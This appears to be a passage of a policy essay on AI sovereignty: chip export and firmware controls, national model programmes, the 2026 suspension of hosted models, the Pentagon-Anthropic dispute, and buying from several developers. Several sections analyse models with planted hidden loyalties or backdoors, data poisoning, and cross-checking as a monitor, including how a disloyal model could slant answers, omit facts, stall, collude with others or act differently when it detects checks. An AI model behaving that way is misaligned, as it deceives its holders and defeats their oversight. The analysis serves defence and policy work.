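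A separate rule on remote use took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could previously rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from using such rentals to get round limits on physical shipments.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Significant means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several linked ones. Total processing performance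 is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

The rule also covers chips already sold, if a data centre later starts serving such customers above the limit. Data centres that were doing so before 19 November have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule needs no special hardware, because it relies on companies to know their customers and obey. But it restricts how people use a chip long after its sale, and an expiring licence in the firmware would enforce such restrictions automatically.

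### A power over every holder

Controls on chips could make AI safety agreements much easier to enforce. If two governments agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would want proof that the other was complying. Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally record a short fingerprint of the weights they were training. A developer would later have to show inspectors that each fingerprint came from a training run it had declared. Inspectors would not need to watch every data centre constantly, and the developer could keep most of its secrets.

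Supporters of diffused control also have reason to want checks on large training runs. A ruler who secretly trained a far more capable model than anyone else's could use it to overwhelm a million citizens' AI assistants without tampering with them, and such checks might expose him before he did.

However, a system that can stop forbidden training can probably also stop permitted use, depending on who writes the rules. Limiting the firmware's initial functions offers only limited protection, because whoever signs the updates can add more later. For example, firmware that may only report a chip's location today could be updated next year to prevent the chip from starting outside approved places. A chip holder can decline an update, but will then miss security fixes and may fail attestation for running an old version.

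Governments may try to force manufacturers to sign firmware. In 2016 an American judge ordered Apple to write and sign a weakened version of the iPhone's software so that the FBI could get into a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew when it found another way in, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. It would be better to settle this before an emergency arises during a disputed election.

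Dependence on American chips is also an aim of American policy. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) states that American technology "should serve as the foundation for the global ecosystem of artificial intelligence". If that technology spreads further, a single order from Washington could affect more holders.

Existing chips probably give an American usurper less control than this suggests. If the assistants were spread in proportion to computing power and he halted every Nvidia chip, about 400,000 of the million would still work, four times as many as he could tolerate. He would also disable many of the companies and security services he hoped to rule. He could shut down assistants in domestic data centres more simply, by ordering the operators to turn off the power. Control through firmware would help him most where holders own their machines or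 keep them abroad.

### Dividing the key

Several designs would prevent any one party from using such controls alone. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a secure processor beside the AI chip, in a tamper-detecting enclosure. It would have access to the chip's instructions and data and enforce agreed rules, for example on the size of a training run. Changing the rules would require approval from several parties, possibly rival governments. Nobody yet sells an AI chip with such a system.

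The number of signatures required to renew a chip's licence determines how many keyholders it takes to stop the chips. If n parties hold keys and a chip needs valid signatures from k of them, any n − k + 1 parties can stop the chips by withholding their signatures.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Parties needed to keep a chip running | Parties needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
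| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures lets any one party stop every chip. If only one signature is required, holders are well protected, but a single party could keep an illegal project going. The choice is easier for firmware updates. If all five must sign an update, any party can block a kill switch that the others want to add, though it can also block an urgent repair.

A modest version of shared control already exists. Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware at start-up, came from a group that included AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It can require a signature from the machine's owner as well as the chip maker's. An owner who used this option could refuse a suspicious update, even one with the maker's genuine signature. When someone rents computing power, though, the cloud company owns the machine, so it can refuse updates and the renter can't.

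Dividing the key works only if the chip matches its published design. Inspectors could take chips apart to check. If 1 per cent of a batch had been altered, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but the inspectors would also have to recognise the change. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a manufacturer could weaken a random-number generator by changing only the doping (added impurities) of some transistors, leaving the visible layout the same. Other researchers later found a way to see such changes with an electron microscope, but this inspection is slow and expensive.

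The keyholders must also be independent of one another. Five agencies that answer to one president are effectively one party, whatever the table says.

### Huawei

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative for holders who fear American control. Huawei designs the chips and provides the software for programming them, so an order to Nvidia would not affect them. But their holders depend on Huawei's firmware keys, and Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. A foreign ministry that replaced all its Nvidia chips with Ascends would be exposed to possible leverage from China instead of the United States.

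The supply of Ascend chips also depends on foreign companies. When the analysis company TechInsights opened samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in 2025, it found processors made in Taiwan by TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei has since turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and announced its own memory, but SMIC still relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to Faisal, the MATCH Act would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. This requirement could reduce the number of new Ascends, but it wouldn't let the US government stop those already running.

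Buyers outside China face a legal risk as well. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules, on the grounds that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The United States might therefore penalise a government that bought both American and Ascend chips so that neither Washington nor Beijing could stop all its systems.

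## National AI programmes

A government can try to build its own AI systems so that neither the United States nor China can stop or steer them. Politicians call this "sovereign AI". *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the idea that countries should control the AI models, computing infrastructure and data they depend on. In practice, a government may call a model sovereign whether it spent billions of dollars training the model or copied a Chinese one onto a server in its capital.

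### Five levels of independence

The table lists what a country can do, roughly from the cheapest step to the most expensive.

| What the country does | Dependence this removes | Dependence this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a foreign model on its own machines | The developer's power to suspend the service, change the model or read requests | Everything in the weights, and the chips |
| Fine-tunes a foreign model | Some of the developer's defaults, such as language and tone | Most of the original weights, with any backdoor that survives |
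| Trains a base model from random numbers | Inherited weights | Flaws in web text, or in answers taken from other models |
| Chooses and records the training data | Unknown sources and undeclared teacher models | Poisoned pages that nobody recognises, and the chips |
| Controls the chips and their firmware | A foreign supplier's power to stop or alter the machines | Foreign chip-making equipment, and disloyal insiders |

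Japan has projects at several of these levels. Its companies and research institutions adapt Nvidia's open Nemotron models to Japanese needs (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan's enterprises and startups adopt Nvidia open models for specialized AI*). The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI has fine-tuned models from Meta and DeepSeek, and is now training a base model called Sawara for factories, government offices and defence. It hopes to release a small version in early 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*). Noetra, a consortium with government backing, is also developing a base model, but plans to use 27,500 Nvidia chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*). Noetra's model could therefore be free of foreign developers' backdoors and still stop working if Nvidia's firmware disabled the chips.

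### When access stops

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, but kept its older models available. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received no specific details of the security concern. It believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and argued that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

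The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the US government on future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which delayed the public launch.

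Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. He may have meant only protection against hackers, and nothing suggests that Anthropic gave the model a hidden loyalty. But a foreign ministry that lost access to a hosted model in June and regained it in July could not check whether it was the same model.

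Smaller cases in 2025 involved ordinary software. In May the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. In July Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Developers also restrict access under their own rules. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic's updated policy on the regions where people may use Claude took effect on 12 November 2026, and eight days later OpenAI began screening services that resell direct access to its models.

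All of these cases involved services that a company runs on its own machines or can switch off remotely. A government running a downloaded open-weight model would not have been affected on 12 June. Fear of losing access is therefore a good reason to run a model domestically, but a weaker reason to train one. Apart from hidden flaws in foreign weights, the best reason to train one is that foreign developers might stop publishing good models, and a country that has never trained a large model could not quickly learn how.

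### South Korea's contest

South Korea launched a contest for a national foundation model (a general-purpose base model) in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. The government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and planned to eliminate teams in stages.

Teams had to build their models "from scratch". According to the government's explanation, quoted in Asia Business Daily, a team could use open-source work but had to show that it had reset the weights to new starting values and retrained them on its own data. Bizhankook describes the aim as freedom from external control or interference. This is a stricter test than most companies' claims of independence have to pass, because a fine-tuned copy of a foreign model would fail it. It isn't clear whether text generated by a foreign model would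 count as a team's own data. If it would, a model could pass after learning a good deal from a foreign one.

In the first round, on 15 January 2026, the science ministry eliminated NC AI for its low score and Naver Cloud for failing the independence test, although Naver's score was high enough to advance. Naver had used an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen without changing its weights. An encoder is the part of a model that turns images or sound into numbers the language model can process. Naver replied that it had an encoder of its own.

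The decision was harsh but defensible. Naver had its own copy of the encoder, so Alibaba could not have used it to switch Naver's model off. But a backdoor in an encoder could be triggered by a pattern in an image, and Naver had done no retraining that might have weakened one. Every assistant built on the model would have shared that risk when processing images.

Upstage faced a more serious accusation that month. The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence included a close match between the two models' normalisation weights, which keep the numbers inside a network at a manageable size. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and he apologised.

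Normalisation weights are poor evidence of descent because most developers start them all at 1, and they tend to stay fairly close to it. The usual measure of similarity between two lists of numbers is the cosine, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. If two unrelated models' weights both average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cosine is about

1² ÷ (1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

As with the accusation against Huawei's Pangu Pro, the similarity shows little unless it is compared with the similarity between unrelated models. Upstage could answer the accusation because it had kept its records. Naver's problem was different because nobody disputed where the encoder came from.

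The ministry recruited a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill one of the empty places, then eliminated it in August. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif's model had scored 47 on an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores.

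The scoring rules help explain the result. In 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, the vice-minister in charge says that benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, experts' judgements for 35 and users' ratings for 25. The Artificial Analysis index made up 25 of the 40 benchmark points. If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index was worth only four points. The best and worst user ratings were five points apart. The vice-minister said Motif's technology was world class but that it did less well on usability. He would not publish the scores for each category because he thought they might unfairly harm the company.

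The three surviving teams were far below the original goal on that index. The world's best model scored at least 47, since Motif's did, so Upstage's 37 was at most 79 per cent of the best score. By late September the government was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. In October it confirmed that the contest would continue, with two finalists due in February 2027. It also confirmed that a separate programme to build a frontier model, one as capable as the world's best, would begin in March. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, as saying that the contest is meant to spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier programme is partly a response to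 cybersecurity threats.

### Rakuten AI 3.0 and Apertus

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A programme promoted by the economy ministry had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data and research. Rakuten did not name a base model in the announcement or the model card.

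The technology blog Kocpc reports that within a day, developers had opened the model's configuration file and found the design listed as DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The number and width of the layers also matched. According to the blog, Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence and later added a notice. The model card for a compressed copy, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, also lists the DeepSeek-V3 architecture. Rakuten's own card lists the same parameter counts as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion in total and 37 billion active for each token.

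Rakuten's model is most likely descended from DeepSeek, since Rakuten described it as "fine-tuned" and the licence was missing. The shared design alone doesn't prove shared weights, as Reka Flash 3 showed. Both models' weights are public, so a comparison of the kind used to trace lineages could show whether one descends from the other.

If the reports are right, Rakuten still usefully improved the model's Japanese, and any company can run the result on its own machines, where DeepSeek cannot withdraw it. But Japan would not have gained a new model lineage. A ministry that used Rakuten AI 3.0 to avoid Chinese models would still have been using whatever Rakuten's training left of DeepSeek's weights, as Cursor's customers were using whatever remained of Kimi.

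Switzerland took the opposite approach with Apertus. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released the model in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when older collections already contained the pages. They published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

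The researchers also included some synthetic text in the training data to study data poisoning and memorisation, and published it as a separate dataset. An outsider could not easily have discovered this by questioning the model. Because the researchers disclosed it, anyone can study the text's effects or retrain the model without it.

Apertus is less independent in its training data and software. Much of its training text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages that other developers can use too, and its training software builds on Nvidia's. A poisoned page or an order to Nvidia could therefore affect Apertus and foreign models together.

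People use Apertus for modest practical work. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, and the news outlet Bajour runs it locally to search years of parliamentary transcripts, according to the supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also accepts images and sound. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it "is not about competing with frontier models".

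### The price of a lineage

| Programme | Reported cost | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | Public funds, total not given | Over 10 million chip-hours, on up to 4,096 chips |
| Korean contest, current stage | About 120 billion won ($90 million) for six months | Rented chips for three teams |
| Korean frontier programme | 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) | Not yet announced |
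| Noetra, Japan | About $6 billion | 27,500 Nvidia chips |

CyberInsider reports the chip-hours for Apertus, and CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports the cost of Noetra. Renting the chips for Apertus at an illustrative $2.50 an hour would have cost about $25 million, not counting salaries and failed experiments. Almost any rich country could afford a separate lineage. A frontier model costs perhaps a hundred times as much, and the country has to keep paying for new ones because each is soon outdated.

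Europe has announced larger sums without saying where the money will come from. The European Commission's plan of June 2026 targets €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather Europe built smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that an all-out race is worth the cost if the gap in ability is only a few percentage points. The Korean scores suggest that the gap can be much wider.

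### Weak and independent, or strong and dependent

Suppose a strong foreign model is worth 100 to a ministry each day it works properly, and a weaker national one is worth 70. If the foreign model has a probability q of being unavailable on a given day, its expected value is 100(1 − q), so the national model is better only if q is above 30 per cent. That might be true during a confrontation with the supplier's government, but not on an ordinary day. The sensible response to the risk of withdrawal is therefore to use the foreign model and keep the national one ready.

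A model that works against its holder changes the calculation. If sabotage would cost the ministry h on the day it happened, and q is now the probability of sabotage, the national model is better when

q > 30 ÷ (100 + h)

If h is 500, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A spare model does not help much here, because nobody switches to it until they notice that something is wrong. For the few tasks where sabotage would be disastrous, such as passing orders to the army, the ministry would have to use the national model all the time.

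The value of 70 also does not reflect differences between kinds of work. Translating a document or finding a filing deadline requires a certain level of skill, and further skill adds little. Bae's case for a frontier programme is strongest in cyber defence, where the attacker's model matters as much as the defender's. A national model that misses flaws an enemy's model can find may leave its holders less safe than a foreign model with a small chance of a hidden loyalty.

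In the example of the million assistants, the number of people who use the national model matters more than its rank. If 150,000 of the assistants run on a sound national model and the rest run on foreign models that share a flaw, a usurper who exploits that flaw leaves 150,000 working, which is too many for his plan to succeed. Those assistants only need to be good enough to organise a strike. But people may not choose a weaker assistant to make their country more resilient. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects that even Korean companies and public bodies would abandon the contest's winner once a Korean frontier model existed. The government could require them to use a national model, but that creates another danger.

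### Dependence on one's own government

The person best placed to seize power in a country is often its current leader. A national programme may protect citizens from the US or Chinese government by giving their own president influence over who builds their assistants, what data the builders use and which teams get chips. In the example, an incumbent who corrupted the national model could silence only 150,000 of the million assistants, but he could silence all of them if he had first made the model compulsory. A national model therefore adds protection as long as it is one choice among several, but can remove protection if it replaces the others.

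Open data would make tampering harder, but random inspection could easily miss it. If documents in Apertus's training data averaged 1,000 tokens, there would be about 15 billion of them. An inspector who read a million at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones. The data becomes much more useful once someone has a suspicion, because anyone can search all of it for a politician's name or an odd phrase.

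Published data is also of little use if the developer secretly trained on something else. Inspectors can check for this by starting from a checkpoint, repeating a short stretch of training on the published data, and seeing whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. Repeating 1 per cent of the Apertus run would cost about $250,000 at the same illustrative rent. Inspectors would miss a loyalty added during a stretch they did not repeat, so they should choose the stretches themselves, after the developer has published everything.

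If a country has several domestic AI teams, a president who wanted to build hidden loyalties into their models would have to corrupt several companies, any of which might talk. South Korea's contest provided this protection almost by accident, and the plan to leave two finalists will reduce it. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University recommends avoiding duplicated spending on datasets, which is reasonable advice about public money, but some duplication keeps the teams independent because a poisoned dataset could compromise every team that shares it. All the teams also depend on one ministry for chips and for their survival in the contest, so the others would understand a threat to one team even if nobody stated it.

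An outside audit would be most useful if the government could not choose or dismiss the auditors. Parliament, the courts or a group of foreign universities might appoint them, and the auditors would have the right to examine the model's weights and publish what they find. Even a thorough audit could miss a well-hidden loyalty, and it would cover only the version the auditors saw. Citizens who download the model can check that its hash matches the audited version's, but those who use a copy hosted by a ministry cannot.

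## Buying from several developers and cross-checking their models

A government that relies on foreign models can at least avoid relying on a single developer. A second developer's model can replace the first if it fails or is withdrawn, and can also check the first model's work. Checking requires more than keeping a replacement in reserve, because someone must run both models on the same work and act when their outputs conflict.

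### The Pentagon and Claude

The US Defense Department had several AI suppliers in 2025 but came to depend on one. It signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Yet until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Analysts used Claude through Maven, a Palantir system that helps them sort intelligence and choose targets.

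Anthropic's terms barred the US defence department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws.

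Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days to do the same.

Replacing what people had built around Claude was harder for the department than installing a different model. Reuters reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, which used prompts and automated tasks that people had made with Anthropic's coding tool. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed in case the two sides settled. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

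The move went faster than Saunders had feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved months earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude. That was about a month after the 180 days ran out.

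This was an easy test, because Claude kept working throughout. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March the department was still using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran, and that its AI chief said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing them. If officials had instead discovered that Claude was secretly loyal to somebody, they would have had to choose between using a disloyal model and having none on those networks.

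Two courts have since ruled in opposite ways on the label. Michael had warned in the memorandum justifying it that the department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The California court found no support for this in the record. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy it had delivered, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On 27 August the court set aside one version of the label as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

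On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other version, which rests on a 2018 law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department cannot keep using an old version forever (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

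If Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, as the government conceded in California, replacing it with them did not make the department safer from a planted loyalty. The appeals court's point about new versions also applies to every supplier, since an update could introduce a hidden loyalty into a model that had been free of one for years.

### What governments buy now

Michael now says that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, already had Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. Konkel and Kelley report in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026) that OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to arrive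 in early July, so adding a supplier that both sides wanted took almost two months longer than planned.

The department seems to want the extra models as replacements and for variety, since Michael described them as suited to different missions but did not describe them as checks on one another. Several models may also share one platform. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" military data-analysis systems. A fault in Maven could therefore affect work done with any developer's model, as a fault in a shared chip could.

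Forethought recommends buying critical AI systems from several independent providers. It also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The second recommendation is at least as important, because a commander with authority over three developers' systems could give all three the same order.

European Union law encourages public bodies to divide large contracts into lots and lets them limit how many lots one bidder can win. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a tender for up to €180 million of cloud services for EU institutions from up to four suppliers. These measures spread contracts among companies, but two cloud companies can host the same model, so an institution that wants unrelated models has to make that a separate requirement.

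### Whether one principal could reach every developer

Dave Banerjee argues that buying from several developers works particularly well against secret loyalties. Somebody has to plant a loyalty, and one principal is unlikely to manage that at every leading developer at once. If Anthropic's model were secretly loyal to a certain person, OpenAI's probably would not be. A government that suspected one developer could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and investigate any differences in their answers.

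He contrasts this with models that develop bad goals by accident. If it is extremely hard to give an AI the right goals, all the developers may fail, because they all face the same difficulty. A planted loyalty depends instead on a particular person's access to a particular company.

Cross-checking models from several developers is a good defence against a rogue chief executive, who has power over one company's training systems and little over its rivals'. It is weaker against states. Banerjee accepts that it fails if one actor can compromise every developer, and recommends better security, logging and monitoring at each. But he also expects several states to have secret access through insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI can automate AI research. A state that can place an agent in one of these companies can probably do the same at others.

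Developers also share people and suppliers. An engineer may work for one developer and then another, and several developers have relied on the security-testing company Irregular to build their tests. An attacker could also reach several developers' models through poisoned web pages, or when one developer trains on a rival's outputs, although nobody has shown a full loyalty spreading by either route.

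A government with legal power over all the developers can influence them without secret agents. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was pressing four leading laboratories to accept the same "all lawful purposes" term. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the label. An open contract term is very different from a hidden loyalty, and a government that demanded hidden loyalties from four companies would have trouble keeping them secret. Still, the dispute shows that competing suppliers can face the same pressure from their largest customer.

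Banerjee's argument also depends on the developers' models being similarly capable, because weaker models won't understand the work they are supposed to check. He thinks one company will probably pull far ahead once AI speeds up AI research, so he calls cross-checking worthwhile but probably not a complete solution. Michael's remark that the leader changes every month, or even every week, suggests that the developers are closely matched for now. If one did pull ahead, a weaker model could still do some checking, because running a program against tests takes less skill than writing it. But it would be much less likely to notice a security hole that a far more capable model had hidden.

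### Three developers at 5 per cent each

Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling a compromised model. The chance that all three models are compromised is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143, or about 14 per cent

A holder who buys from all three developers is therefore nearly three times as likely to have at least one disloyal model as one who buys from a single developer. Whether that matters depends on how many models must agree before anything happens. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the compromised models work together.

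| Rule for acting | Chance that compromised models can force a harmful action (per cent) | Chance that they can block a useful one (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's model decides | 5 | 5 |
| Any one of three can act | 14.3 | 0.01 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All three must agree | 0.01 | 14.3 |

Requiring all three models to agree suits a decision such as firing a missile, where a wrong action is usually far worse than a delay. It would be a terrible rule for citizens organising a strike, because a usurper only needs the strikers' assistants to stall. The strikers would do better to send each message through all three assistants, so that it gets out if any one of them works.

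These rules help only if the holder gives all three models the same decision. Governments are more likely to divide the work, using one model for translation, another for code and a third for logistics. Each model then acts alone on its share, so the government faces the 14 per cent chance. The same is true of an army that buys a third of its drones from each developer. If a third of the drones were enough to seize the capital, dividing the order would increase the danger unless the other two thirds could intervene in time.

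The figure of 1 in 8,000 also rises sharply if the developers share even a small risk. Suppose each developer's total risk is still 5 per cent, but 1 percentage point of it is the chance that one state has infiltrated all three. The chance that all three models are compromised is then at least 1 per cent, or 80 times the original figure. Buying from a fourth or fifth developer that the same state had also infiltrated would not bring it below 1 per cent.

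No voting rule protects secrets. If a ministry shows a confidential document to three models so that they can check one another, any one of them might leak it. On the same assumptions, the risk of exposing the document to a disloyal model rises from 5 per cent with one model to 14 per cent with three. A ministry should therefore either leave its most sensitive material out of cross-checking or run the models on machines with no outside connection.

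### What a comparison can catch

Comparison works best when somebody can establish the right answer. If two assistants give a lawyer different filing deadlines, she can look up the court's rules. Comparing the text of code is little use because honest models write the same program in different ways. A holder can instead run both programs on the same inputs, or ask one model to search the other's code for security holes. The holder should repair any hole that turns up, even without knowing whether it was an accident.

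Finding out whether a model is disloyal is harder than correcting its answers. Suppose two honest models disagree on 5 per cent of factual questions, and a disloyal one gives a deliberately false answer once in 1,000. In 10,000 questions there would be about 500 ordinary disagreements and 10 deliberate falsehoods. Someone who looked up the right answer each time would correct all 510, but only 2 per cent would be evidence of a hidden loyalty. Some falsehoods would also go unnoticed, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes and the model used as a check might give the same false answer.

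A confirmed case would be valuable well beyond the ministry that found it. Banerjee points out that if investigators can trace a loyalty to whoever planted it, the AI companies can shut that person out and retrain the model. This works better against an employee than against a foreign state, which can send somebody else.

Advice is much harder to compare. If a president asks three models whether to call out the army during a riot, honest models could give different reasonable answers, and a disloyal one could give whichever of these suited its principal. It could also leave something out, such as the name of a general who might refuse an unlawful order. Another model would catch the omission only if it had information about the general and treated him as relevant.

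Slow influence that is invisible in any one answer may still show up across thousands. Suppose two models each summarise 10,000 news stories about a politician, and one model's summaries are favourable 50 per cent of the time and the other's 52 per cent. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.7 points, so a gap of 2 points probably reflects a real difference between the models. But the ministry would find the gap only if it thought to count summaries about that politician. It also couldn't tell from the gap which model was slanted, or whether anyone had intended the slant, since commercial models already differ in political leanings.

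Like audits, these checks are of little use if the model can detect them. A ministry could send a random sample of finished work to a second developer's model without telling the first developer. Checking finished work would suit reports and code, which people can correct later, but it would come too late for an action that nobody can undo.

### Three products from one lineage

The three products give none of this protection if they come from the same base model. If that model has a 5 per cent chance of containing a loyalty that survives in all three, the chance that all three are compromised is 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 8,000. Requiring all three to agree would then not reduce the risk of a harmful action. It could make the holder less careful, because three matching answers look like strong evidence when they may have only one source.

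Buyers can easily mistake products that share a model for independent ones when a supplier doesn't disclose its base model, as Cursor at first didn't for Composer 2. A ministry might buy a legal assistant, a search tool and an email program from three companies, with all three products sending its requests to the same developer's model. If the developer withdrew that model, all three could stop working on the same day, so none could replace another.

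A contract can reduce the risk by requiring each supplier to name the base model, the teacher models and the hosting company, and to tell the buyer before changing any of them. Advance notice is important because a supplier can move a product to a different base model without changing the product's name, so two products that were independent when a ministry bought them might share a base model a year later.

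### When each model serves a different principal

If three developers' models are secretly loyal to three different people, the loyalties will sometimes check one another. Suppose a ministry uses one model loyal to a foreign president, one loyal to that president's main rival and one loyal to the head of an AI company. If the first slants a report in the president's favour, the second would probably point it out, because doing so helps the rival. The ministry could then catch the slant even if none of its models were honest.

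Cross-checking fails when the models' hidden principals want the same thing. If each model were loyal to the chief executive of the company that made it, and the ministry asked all three to review a bill to regulate AI companies, they might all recommend weaker rules. The ministry would treat their agreement as independent advice because the models came from competing developers. Principals who knew about one another could also agree to have their models overlook each other's slants.

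If each model independently had a 5 per cent risk of being compromised, two or more would be compromised in only 0.7 per cent of cases, so a holder would rarely have models secretly loyal to several different parties. If Banerjee is right that several states will have insiders at the leading companies, this could become common.

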